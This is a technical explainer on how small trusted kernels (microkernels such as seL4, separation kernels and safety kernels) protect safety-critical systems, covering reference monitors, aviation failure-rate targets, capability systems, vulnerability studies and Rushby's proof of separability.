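# Safety kernels and microkernels for safety-critical and autonomous systems

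## What a kernel is and why critical systems keep it small

A kernel is the part of a computer system that runs with full privilege, or that every critical action must pass through. In a laptop or phone, it is the core of the operating system, the code that divides memory and processor time among programs and controls the hardware for them. Flight controls, car brakes and pacemakers also depend on kernels, which their designers usually try to keep very small. Nothing underneath a kernel can catch its errors, so its code has to be correct, and people can establish that only when there is little code to check.

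### Privilege and the reach of a single bug

A processor runs code in at least two modes. In privileged mode, code may do anything the hardware allows, including rearranging memory, starting a device, and switching off the interrupts that timers and devices use to signal the processor. Applications run in unprivileged mode, usually called user mode, where the hardware blocks these operations. When an application needs something it cannot do itself, such as reading a file, it executes a special instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns to the application in user mode.

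Memory protection depends on the same split. Each program normally works in its own address space, a private set of addresses that the hardware translates into locations in physical memory. Only privileged code can access the translation tables. If a program's table has no entry for a piece of memory, the program cannot refer to it. A faulty music player that writes to random addresses either damages its own data or triggers a hardware exception, in which case the kernel shuts it down while everything else keeps running.

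Memory protection does not confine privileged code the way it confines ordinary programs. In a conventional ("monolithic") operating system, the file system, network code and device drivers all run in privileged mode and share one address space. A sound-card driver that writes to a wrong address can overwrite the tables that keep programs apart, and an attacker who takes over that driver can do so deliberately.

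Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, roughly estimates that a mainstream operating system contains thousands of such mistakes. These systems run to tens of millions of lines, and an old rule of thumb puts one to three bugs in every thousand lines, so the total is in the thousands even with some allowance for better modern code. At the same rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have ten to thirty bugs. This comparison somewhat overstates the small kernel's advantage, because much of Linux's source consists of drivers for hardware that any given machine doesn't have, and the functions a small kernel leaves out still have to run somewhere, bugs included. But those functions run in user mode, where the damage stays local. A small kernel doesn't guarantee security, however. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small kernels.

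### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that the guarantee fails if the component fails, not that the component is reliable. Heiser describes this as having "no Plan B" on microkerneldude's page *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2020).

The trusted computing base depends on the guarantee being made. It nearly always includes the kernel but seldom consists of the kernel alone. For example, the guarantee that a car's music player can never alter the memory of its braking software depends on the kernel, the processor, the startup code and the compiler used to build the kernel. The guarantee that the brakes engage within a fraction of a second of the driver pressing the pedal depends on all of these, plus the braking software, the pedal sensor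 and the timing of the whole chain from pedal to brakes.

The classic account of what such a kernel must be like comes from the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program. Repairing existing systems did not look promising, because every known attempt by "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into systems as a test, had succeeded. Anderson noted that a failed attempt would not have proved a system secure, since the team might have missed a flaw.

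The panel proposed to build on an idea called the reference monitor: a check on every reference that any program makes to data, to a device or to another program. One can picture a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might want to reach. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute, and an empty cell means no access. The mechanism that enforces the table has to meet three requirements:

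1. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check no longer needs to pass it.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs are themselves part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, or that it is always invoked.

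Anderson applied these requirements to a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III operating system on the HIS 635 computer. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. Several successful break-ins had already shown that it was not tamperproof. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to today's mainstream kernels, which are roughly a hundred times larger.

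Anderson called the software part of the mechanism the "security kernel", and later uses of "kernel" in critical systems owe a good deal to it. The concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that nobody can physically alter the machine, and that the hardware works. Anderson also wanted compilers to be certified free of hidden "trap doors" or their output to be checked independently, which implies that a small kernel can still have a large trusted computing base.

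Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles drawn from experience with systems that had failed. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple. This matters for protection because normal users never try the unwanted paths that a mistake can open, so somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Remembered results of earlier checks should be distrusted, because permissions may have changed since. *Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access the job requires, which limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that need auditing. *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless it has been granted. A mistake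 in such a design tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets an intruder in unnoticed. Four decades later, Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the original printed page to a computer-security class.

### Safety and security

Safety means that a system does not harm people or things. Security means that an attacker gains nothing from it, whether secrets, money or control. The two can conflict. For example, a door that unlocks when the power fails helps people escape a fire but also lets burglars in.

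For a long time, different people worked on safety and security. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, surveyed the engineering of critical systems and found separate traditions with their own vocabulary and methods. Security researchers built systems around kernels, while the nuclear industry relied on protection systems, separate equipment that shuts a reactor down when its readings leave a permitted range. The division is still visible in aviation's terminology, where the training company Sassofia (2023) defines an outside "event" to include gusts, lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires, but not sabotage.

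That exclusion was reasonable when an attacker had to reach the machine in person, but a radio link allows attacks from a distance. Heiser uses the heart pacemaker as an example on microkerneldude. Early pacemakers needed a few hundred lines of code to handle a sensor or two, a control loop and an electrode. Later models adapt to exercise, so physicians have to tune them, which requires a radio. The radio's drivers and communication software push the total into the hundreds of thousands of lines, and a bug in that software may give a stranger access to the control loop.

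Traditional safety engineering treats faults as random, rare and independent, so the chance of two occurring at once is the product of two small probabilities. Heiser argues that software breaks all three assumptions because large programs contain many faults, an attacker who knows the right input can trigger one at will, and the first successful exploit often makes the next one possible. Heiser promotes his own kernel, but the argument does not depend on the choice of kernel. It does need a refinement from Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). A software fault always causes a failure under the right circumstances, but those circumstances arise with some probability. Failure rates for software are therefore meaningful when the inputs come from weather, traffic and ordinary use, but not when an adversary chooses them. A connected machine receives both kinds of input,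 so its designers have to assume that an attacker already controls the radio software and still keep that attacker from reaching any component that could kill someone.

### Criticality levels and the one-in-a-billion target

Safety standards grade software by the worst effect its failure could have. Civil aviation has the best-known scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on certifying large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a permitted probability for each.

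| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
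| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last row is the source of the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Rushby's 2009 paper explains why the figure is so small. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If the aircraft has ten critical subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are a hundred such failures to prevent. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be no more than about one in a billion per hour.

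The FAA warns against relying on the 10⁻⁹ figure. The values date from the Concorde programme and are not accident-rate goals. A calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. A separate rule forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, and designers must assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely they seem.

A manufacturer cannot practically confirm such a low failure rate by testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then about 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. Running ten copies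 at once would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years. At the aviation rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each wait is ten times shorter, but 10,000 copies would still take about 11 years on average to produce one failure.

Testing for a period without failures is no quicker. A system that fails at a constant rate λ survives T hours with probability e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester must run the system without failure until e^(−λT) falls to 0.05 for λ = 10⁻⁹, which takes about three billion hours.

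Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the failure rate was low enough, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and to vote on the outputs. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand times would together reach one in a billion if they failed independently, but experiments showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Rushby puts the practical limit of statistical testing at around 10⁻⁴, five orders of magnitude short of the target.

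Regulators fill the gap with evidence about how developers built the software. DO-178B, the aviation guideline in force when Rushby wrote, had five levels, from E up to A, with 28 assurance objectives at level D, 57 at C, 65 at B and 66 at A. Rushby asked why the eight objectives added between levels C and B should cut the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. The best available answer, which he takes from Bev Littlewood, is that the objectives raise the probability that the software has no faults at all. That probability is not a failure rate, but it limits the chance of failure, because software cannot be more likely to fail than to contain a fault. Evidence that software has no faults comes from analysis and proof, which get much harder as programs grow. Aviation's approach therefore also leads to Anderson's third requirement, that the kernel be small enough to analyze and test.

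Grading creates a problem when software of different grades shares a computer. The FAA observes in the preamble to its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that aircraft systems are far more integrated than they were in 1970, when it set the original criteria. If a fault in the cabin entertainment system can reach the flight controls, the entertainment system has to meet the flight controls' standard, level A. Either all the software on the shared computer must meet level A, or a component that meets it must keep the rest apart.

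### Three kinds of kernel

That "something" is usually a kernel, but engineers use the word for three different designs.

A **microkernel** is an operating-system kernel that contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and network code run as ordinary programs. Microkernels came out of operating-systems research, and the best-known family began with L4 in the 1990s and includes the mathematically verified seL4.

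A **separation kernel** divides one computer into partitions that interact only through declared channels, so each partition behaves much like a separate machine. John Rushby proposed it in 1981 as a simpler foundation for secure systems than the security kernels of the time.

A **safety kernel** is a small trusted component that enforces safety rules independently of the control software, by blocking or replacing dangerous commands. The idea grew out of the security kernel. In "Kernels for Safety?", Rushby asked which kinds of safety rules such a component can enforce.

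Microkernels and separation kernels control access to memory, devices and processor time, but have no information about speed or altitude. They can stop a car's entertainment system from interfering with the braking software, but they can't stop the braking software from issuing a wrong command. A safety kernel can block that command, as long as other software cannot overwrite the kernel or deprive it of processor time. It often relies on an underlying microkernel or separation kernel for that protection.

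## Microkernels: moving the operating system out of the kernel

In a microkernel design, ordinary programs, usually called servers, do most of the operating system's work. An application requests a file or a sensor reading by sending a message to a server. For decades, the main objection to this design was the time these messages take.

### The nucleus, Mach and the charge of slowness

In 1970, before the term "microkernel" was in use, Per Brinch Hansen described the "nucleus" of the RC 4000, a Danish minicomputer. The nucleus ran processes and carried messages between them. It was meant to be a general-purpose base without policies of its own, so that others could build the actual operating system on top. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) traces microkernels back to this design.

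Microkernels became popular in the 1980s, when the best known was Mach, from Carnegie Mellon University. But Mach was slow, and IBM's attempt to build an operating system on it, Workplace OS, failed at a cost that Biggs and colleagues put at two billion dollars. By 1993, some researchers were arguing that any microkernel would be slow.

QNX, a commercial microkernel, passed messages between processes faster than Mach. *On µ-Kernel Construction* (Liedtke, 1995) collected published timings for sending one byte to another process and getting it back. QNX took 76 microseconds on a 33 MHz Intel 486 processor, while Mach took 230 microseconds on a faster, 50 MHz 486. QNX became widely used in embedded systems, the computers inside cars and industrial equipment. It also ran on BlackBerry's tablets and phones for a time, but limited compatibility and performance ended that use, according to *Microkernel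 Goes General* (Chen, Miao et al., 2024), a paper on Huawei's HongMeng kernel.

### One request, step by step

A single request illustrates the overhead. Suppose an application on seL4 needs a reading from a sensor whose driver runs as a separate user-mode process.

1. The application puts its request in the processor's registers, together with the number of a slot in its capability table. A capability identifies one object and grants its holder certain rights over that object, and no program can forge one. Here the object is a communication channel to the driver. The application then executes the system-call instruction, and the processor enters privileged mode.
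2. The kernel looks in the slot. If the slot is empty, or the capability in it does not include the right to send, the kernel refuses and the driver never receives the request.
3. If the driver is waiting for work, the kernel suspends the application, notes that the driver may answer it, and switches to the driver's address space. The processor returns to user mode and runs the driver, with the request already in the registers.
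4. The driver reads the sensor through device registers that the system has mapped into the driver's address space. If the sensor is not ready, the driver waits. The sensor's interrupt later enters the kernel, which passes it to the driver as a notification.
5. The driver puts the reading in the registers and makes a system call of its own to reply. The kernel switches back to the application's address space, and the application continues with its answer.

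Even when the reading is available immediately, this takes four switches between user and privileged mode and two changes of address space. A monolithic kernel needs only two mode switches, because its driver is already inside the kernel. For large amounts of data, the two processes can share memory and use the message only to signal that the data are there.

In return, a crash in the driver does not spread beyond it, although the application may still lose its sensor. However, many devices can write to memory directly, without involving the processor, so a hijacked driver could use its device to overwrite the kernel. To prevent this, the system needs an IOMMU, hardware that restricts the memory each device can reach.

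### Liedtke's answer

Jochen Liedtke, a researcher at the German National Research Center for Computer Science, thought existing microkernels were slow because their designers had built them badly. *Improving IPC by Kernel Design*, his 1993 paper, reported that a short message typically took about 100 microseconds on a 50 MHz processor, while his own kernel, L3, took 5. L3 was 22 times faster than Mach for 8-byte messages but only 3 times faster for 4-kilobyte messages, where copying the data takes up more of the time.

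The 1995 paper showed that entering and leaving Mach's kernel on a 486 took about 900 processor cycles. The hardware instructions for this need only 107, so Mach used about 800 cycles for its own bookkeeping. L3 entered and left its kernel in 123 to 180 cycles.

Liedtke also had to explain measurements by Bradley Chen and Brian Bershad, who had compared Mach, with a Unix server on top, to a monolithic Unix on the same hardware. Programs on Mach spent up to a quarter of a cycle more per instruction waiting for memory, and faster messages alone would not fix that. Liedtke traced nearly all of the difference to misses in the processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used code and data. The misses occurred mostly because the system used so much code and data. Liedtke concluded that the Mach kernel itself was the source, assuming that the Unix server used the cache much as the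 equivalent part of a monolithic kernel does. The measurements supported that assumption but did not prove it. By contrast, L3 used less than a kilobyte of cache for a short message.

Small size therefore mattered for speed as well as safety, and Liedtke gave a rule for achieving it, now known as the minimality principle. A function may stay in the kernel only if moving it out, where people could write competing versions, would prevent the system from doing what it is required to do. Address spaces stay in the kernel because a program that could edit its own translation tables could access any other program's memory. Threads (the activities that run inside address spaces), messages, and the identifiers a receiver uses to determine who sent a message also stay. Device drivers can move out, as can most memory management, since an ordinary process can decide which program gets each page as long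 as the kernel carries out the change.

Liedtke accepted the large drawback that a fast microkernel has to fit its processor closely. Even moving from the 486 to the compatible Pentium affected algorithms in about half of the kernel's modules. Later kernels in the family were less tied to one processor, and seL4, written mostly in C, runs on Arm, x86 and RISC-V.

In *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems*, Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (1997) tested L3's successor, L4, with real programs. They moved the whole Linux kernel into a user-mode server on L4 and compared it with ordinary Linux. On a benchmark that simulates many users, maximum throughput fell by only about 5%. A version of Linux on a Mach-derived kernel lost five to seven times as much.

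The Linux developer Ingo Molnar (1997) called the paper "largely misleading" on the Linux mailing list, arguing that L4 in this form was little more than a library for passing on system calls. The objection is partly justified, because Linux was still one large program and a bug in one of its drivers could still crash its file system. The experiment showed that a boundary underneath Linux adds little overhead, but it did not measure the overhead of splitting an operating system into many servers.

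Some early message timings were also too low. *Achieved IPC performance (still the foundation for extensibility)* (Liedtke, Elphinstone and colleagues, 1997) gave 45 cycles for a message on the Alpha processor. According to *Microkernel Performance Metrics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, that figure came from an incomplete kernel, and the finished one needed 70 to 80 cycles.

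Kernel design still makes a large difference to message-passing speed. *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) cites measurements of a message and its reply on an Intel Skylake processor. seL4 took 986 cycles, of which the hardware's mode-switching instructions unavoidably took 790. Fiasco.OC, another L4-family kernel, took 2,717 cycles, and Google's Zircon took 8,157.

Heiser also tested a system made of many small servers, which the 1997 experiment had not done. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, divides its network code among a driver and several small modules. Receiving a packet and sending it back takes 15 switches between processes, compared with 2 on Linux. Yet on a one-gigabit connection, LionsOS used roughly a third to a half as much processor time per byte as Linux. Heiser attributes this to LionsOS executing far less code, with under 1,000 lines of shared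 network software against about a million in Linux. The result is hard to treat as a pure test of kernel structure, because LionsOS is for devices with a fixed job and omits much of what Linux offers. But it does show that a finely divided system can be fast when its parts are simple.

### Capabilities, delegation and the confused deputy

Isolation would do little good if every process could send any request to every server. Liedtke's kernels reliably identified the sender of each request and left the server to accept or refuse it. Liedtke considered and rejected capabilities stored in programs' own memory, because a program could copy one and pass it to an untrusted party without the server's permission.

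seL4 avoids this problem by keeping capabilities in tables that only the kernel can change. A process refers to a capability by its slot number, and a made-up number leads to an empty slot. Jero, Furgala and colleagues, in *Practical Principle of Least Privilege for Secure Embedded Systems*, describe the two operations that make the scheme flexible. A process can delegate access by having the kernel copy a capability to another process, and it can later revoke what it delegated. In seL4, the copy may carry the same rights as the original or fewer, but never more. A process with read and write access to a page of memory can therefore give a logging program a read-only copy.

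Revoking access must also revoke it for any process to which the first recipient passed it on. L4 already handled this for memory. A process could "map" one of its pages into another process's address space, and the recipient could map it onward. When the first process "flushed" the page, the kernel removed it from every address space that had received it, directly or indirectly. The kernel kept a tree for each page of physical memory, recording which address space had received it from which. seL4 uses revocable capabilities for its other objects too, including threads and communication channels.

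Capabilities also help with the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. In Hardy's example, a compiler on a shared machine had permission to write to a billing file so that it could record charges. Users could tell the compiler where to put its output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler did.

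The compiler could make this mistake because the user supplied the file's name and the compiler supplied the permission to write to it. In a capability system, the user gives the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there. This protection depends on servers working this way. Even on seL4, a file server that accepts file names as plain text and opens the files with its own rights can still be tricked.

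Heiser argues that nearly all other systems remain exposed because they attach a list of permitted users to each object. The only exception he allows among commercial embedded systems is L4Re, which is built on Fiasco.OC. That looks too strict, since Chen and colleagues classify Google's Zircon, which runs in smart speakers, as a capability-based kernel.

### Where the kernel gets its memory

A kernel needs memory for its own records. Each new process needs translation tables, and each thread needs a block that stores its registers while it is not running. Most kernels take this memory from a common pool, so a program that creates threads without limit can use up the pool and stop other programs from working.

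seL4 has no such pool. After starting up, it hands capabilities for all free memory to the first user process, which divides the memory among the others. This free memory is "untyped", and nobody can use it until its holder asks the kernel to "retype" it into a particular kind of object. To create a thread, a process gives up a piece of its own untyped memory, and the kernel turns it into a thread record. A piece of memory has only one type at a time, so a process cannot keep writing to memory that now holds the kernel's records. When the holder revokes the original capability, the memory becomes untyped again.

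A process can therefore exhaust only the memory it already holds. The first process can give two subsystems separate shares of memory and let each manage its own. Processor time needs a separate mechanism, because a process can occupy the processor without running out of memory.

The minimality principle makes seL4 hard to use. The kernel comes without a file system, network software or drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful projects so far have either involved seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. LionsOS is an attempt to make seL4 easier to use. Its driver for one Ethernet controller, which a second-year student wrote, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. If a device has no native driver, LionsOS can run the Linux one inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. This is slower,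 and the driver then depends on all of the Linux code around it, so Heiser advises against it for safety-critical devices.

### Would a microkernel have stopped Linux's worst flaws?

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the security benefit by examining all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated "critical" up to late 2017. Each scored at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have done on a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions.

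The three researchers judged the damage from the position of a hypothetical application that has no bugs of its own and needs the network, stored files and the display. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled any disagreements. They excluded three flaws for lack of information, leaving 112.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack no longer affects the application | 33 | 29% |
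| Same, but only if the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

The first row includes a flaw in a driver for wireless USB devices. A crafted network packet could make the driver copy too much data into memory, perhaps letting the attacker run code with full privilege. On a microkernel, the attacker would control only the driver, which needs access to little besides the Wi-Fi server. The second row includes a mistake in how Linux handled certain memory pages on some Nexus devices. Managing such pages is a kernel's job, so a microkernel could contain the same mistake unless someone had proved its code correct.

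One of the five flaws in the last row involves a touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared hardware connection inside the phone, and an attacker could use that connection to replace the software that starts the phone, taking control before any kernel ran.

The researchers conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but this figure is less solid than the 29% and 40% for flaws that would disappear. It rests on the argument that a flaw is not critical once it no longer gives control of the whole machine, and the researchers did not recalculate the severity scores. Those scores also depend on how easily an attacker can reach a flaw and how much data is at risk, so a remotely exploitable flaw in a file server might still score above 9.

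Some of the classifications were close calls. One file-system flaw exposes all stored files. The researchers say they classified it as a threat to availability only, because a careful application would have encrypted its data, but their full list of scores also marks it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. Their reasoning also assumes a best case, since most existing programs trust the operating system completely.

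The researchers allow for a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, but the flaws in their sample are not independent draws. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017. Twelve with almost consecutive identifiers all received the same score, which suggests they were related bugs reported together. More importantly, the researchers count the flaws that a redesign would remove but not those that the new server code would add.

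Heiser, who helped create seL4, went further in microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), writing that security is "only achievable with a (verified) microkernel design". The study does not establish that, because it compared no other remedies. A second sample supports its more modest finding that most serious Linux flaws lie in code that need not run with full privilege. Chen and colleagues attribute 90% of about 1,000 Linux vulnerabilities from four recent years to file systems, drivers and other modules, though they also work on a microkernel.

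Commercial microkernels are a useful check on these estimates. Heiser lists QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx as systems with critical vulnerabilities but gives no details, and the location of a flaw matters. CVE-2021-22156, which BlackBerry disclosed in QNX in 2021, was in the memory-allocation function of the C library that applications use, so an attacker could exploit it without any mistake in the kernel. Flaws in the kernel itself are also to be expected, because the 12 Linux flaws in the table's second row concern work that every kernel must do, and an unverified microkernel could contain any of them.

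### HongMeng's concessions to speed and compatibility

Most microkernels run a small, fixed set of programs. Huawei wanted one that could also run a phone, with its many apps and hundreds of devices. Its microkernel, HongMeng, now runs on tens of millions of phones, routers and vehicles. Chen and colleagues report that with every service in user mode, a phone sent about 41,000 messages a second, compared with 600 on a router. Besides the message overhead, the file system and the memory manager both had to keep track of the same file data, which took extra time and about 50 megabytes of memory.

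Huawei responded by relaxing isolation where its overhead was highest. HongMeng sorts services into three classes. Ordinary services and third-party drivers run in user mode, as on any microkernel. Speed-critical services that Huawei has validated run in privileged mode, where processor features keep them out of each other's memory. This halves the overhead of messages between them, but an attacker who defeats those features is already in privileged mode. The third class is not isolated from the kernel. In practice it contains only one component, which translates Linux system calls into messages.

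On phones, HongMeng also merges the file system with the memory manager. When a program accesses file data that is not yet in its address space, separate services take 7,092 cycles to supply it, while the merged version takes 3,785, close to Linux's 3,432. But merging them means that a bug in the file system can corrupt the memory manager, which has access to every application's memory.

Capabilities also caused delays, because a service had to call the kernel each time it updated an object such as a translation table. HongMeng lets selected services access some kernel objects directly by mapping the pages that contain them into the services' address spaces. The kernel then cannot check individual operations or revoke access along a chain of recipients. To limit the risk, Huawei allows direct writes only to objects that contain plain values, so that a wrong value cannot send the kernel to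 a wrong address.

Phones and vehicles needed more than 700 drivers, and Huawei estimated that rewriting them would take over 5,000 person-years. HongMeng runs the Linux drivers unmodified in a user-mode container that includes the parts of Linux they depend on. For a few speed-critical devices, such as flash storage, a second driver in privileged mode handles the data while the Linux driver does the rest.

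Huawei measured apps starting 17% faster than on its own tuned version of Linux, although custom scheduling accounts for part of the gain. Creating a process takes four times as long, 1,280 microseconds against 323. The core kernel has 90,000 lines, several times as many as seL4, and the developers found a complete correctness proof unsustainable as the code grew.

Heiser doubts that the concessions were necessary. Huawei's phones make about 61,000 system calls a second. If each needed two message round trips at seL4's speed, the switching would use about 4% of one 3 GHz processor core. But this is an average, and Huawei's complaint was partly about moments when the user is waiting. Fetching file data and keeping the two services' records consistent took 16% of app start-up time. Heiser lists such double bookkeeping among the costs of a general-purpose system and names process creation as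 the real test. His group's general-purpose system on seL4 was still at an early stage in 2025, so nobody has yet shown that a strict microkernel can run a phone as fast as Linux.

Huawei makes a different trade-off in car dashboards and in the protected part of its phones that handles secrets, where HongMeng keeps all services in user mode. If a driver in that protected part crashes, the system restarts it within a few hundred milliseconds, whereas a monolithic kernel would need a full reboot.

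## Separation kernels: making one computer behave like several

A microkernel such as seL4 or HongMeng creates processes and allocates memory while the system runs, whereas a separation kernel usually does neither. The designer decides in advance which partitions will exist, what memory and devices each one gets, and which partitions may send messages to which others. The kernel enforces that plan. The idea came from military computing, where security kernels had run into problems.

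### Rushby's argument against one policy for everything

The security kernels of the 1970s enforced a single policy on every program. In military systems, that policy let information flow from a lower classification to a higher one, but not the reverse. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) showed that this rule works badly for a print spooler, the program that queues documents for a printer. The spooler has to read documents of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. It should delete each file after printing it, but deleting a low-level file counts as a flow from high to low, so the kernel forbids it. Designers usually called the spooler a "trusted process" and exempted it from the rule.

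Each exemption weakens the case for having a kernel, because anyone trying to show that the system is secure must examine the trusted processes too. In 1981 nobody had a precise account of what to prove about the kernel and trusted processes together. The ACCAT Guard was an extreme case. It passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve every message sent to the less classified system. Its builders chose a kernel that allowed messages to flow only upward, to the more classified system, so every downward message needed trusted processes designed to bypass the kernel. Verifying those processes took far more resources than planned.

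In 1981, Rushby objected mainly to this mixing of two jobs. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), he added that security kernels tend to be large, complex and unstructured.

His alternative starts from physically separate machines. Each user has a private computer connected only to a shared file server. Users of different classifications can reach each other only through that server, so it alone has to enforce the classification rules. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement inside one computer, and software in one partition should be unable to detect that it shares a processor with the others. The file server runs in a partition and still enforces the classification rules. Because the kernel itself contains no such rules, the file server needs no exemption.

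Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built a kernel of this kind, the Secure User Environment, for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up about 10 kilobytes, including its data. Each partition had a fixed area of memory, and each device belonged permanently to one partition, which also contained its driver. The kernel switched between partitions, passed on interrupts, carried messages, and did little else. Its designers banned devices from writing to memory directly. Each partition ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor, so one faulty partition could stop all the others. Rushby considered this a reliability problem, not a security problem, but in flight controls it would be a safety problem.

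### An example with three partitions

Rushby illustrated the approach with a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A similar layout works for a drone. Its radio partition contains the antenna driver and the network software, its encryption partition holds the keys, and its flight-control partition reads the sensors and drives the motors. The designer allows these flows:

| From | To radio | To encryption | To flight control |
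|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | – | Encrypted packets | Nothing |
| Encryption | Encrypted packets | – | Authenticated commands |
| Flight control | Nothing | Position and status | – |

An attacker who takes over the radio partition through a bug in the network software still cannot read the keys or write to flight control's memory. If the attacker forges a command, the encryption partition rejects it because it fails the authentication check. The trusted computing base for this protection consists of the hardware, the kernel and the encryption software. It no longer includes the network software, which is probably the largest and most exposed of the three programs.

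The attacker can still drop every packet or resend old, genuine commands, and the kernel cannot prevent either. The encryption partition must detect resent commands, and flight control needs a safe fallback for when commands stop arriving.

The layout gets harder to defend if flight control also needs the radio's signal strength, so that the drone can turn back before it loses contact. That requires a channel that bypasses the encryption partition. Rushby's device had a similar problem because packet headers had to cross unencrypted. He put a small "censor" on that channel to check that the traffic looked like legitimate headers. On the drone, a censor could let through only a single number between 0 and 100, a few times a second. A hijacked radio could still report a false signal strength, but it could not send anything else through that channel.

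### Proof of separability

In the early 1980s, the accepted way to verify a security kernel was to track which data each operation touched. This method fails on a separation kernel's most basic operation, switching from one partition to another. The kernel saves the first partition's registers and loads the second's, which touches both partitions' data, so the method reports a leak where there is none. It also does not cover interrupts, which intrusion tests had shown to be a weak point.

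Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, proposed comparing the shared computer with a set of imaginary private machines, one for each partition. If every partition sees exactly what its private machine would have shown it, nothing has leaked. Let view(P, s) stand for everything that partition P can perceive when the whole computer is in state s. The kernel has to meet six conditions for every partition P:

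1. When P executes an operation, its new view depends only on its old one: view(P, op(s)) = op′(view(P, s)), where op′ is the matching operation on P's private machine.
2. When another partition executes an operation, P's view stays the same: view(P, op(s)) = view(P, s).
3. Only P's own devices can affect P's view. If inputs i and j are the same as far as P's devices are concerned, then view(P, input(s, i)) = view(P, input(s, j)).
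4. The effect of an input on P's view depends on nothing else that P cannot see. If view(P, s) = view(P, t), then view(P, input(s, i)) = view(P, input(t, i)).
5. The output of P's devices depends only on P's view. If view(P, s) = view(P, t), those devices produce the same output in both states.
6. P's next operation depends only on P's view. If P is running in both s and t, and view(P, s) = view(P, t), the next operation is the same.

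On the drone, condition 2 means that the network software runs without changing any byte that flight control can see. Condition 3 covers an interrupt from the radio chip that arrives while flight control is running.

Each condition concerns a single step, so a verifier can check the kernel's operations one at a time and use induction to extend the result to runs of any length. Rushby proved that such conditions are sufficient for a simplified machine that receives all its input at the start. For a machine whose devices deliver input as it runs, he asserted the conditions without deriving them, because he could find no simpler definition of security to derive them from.

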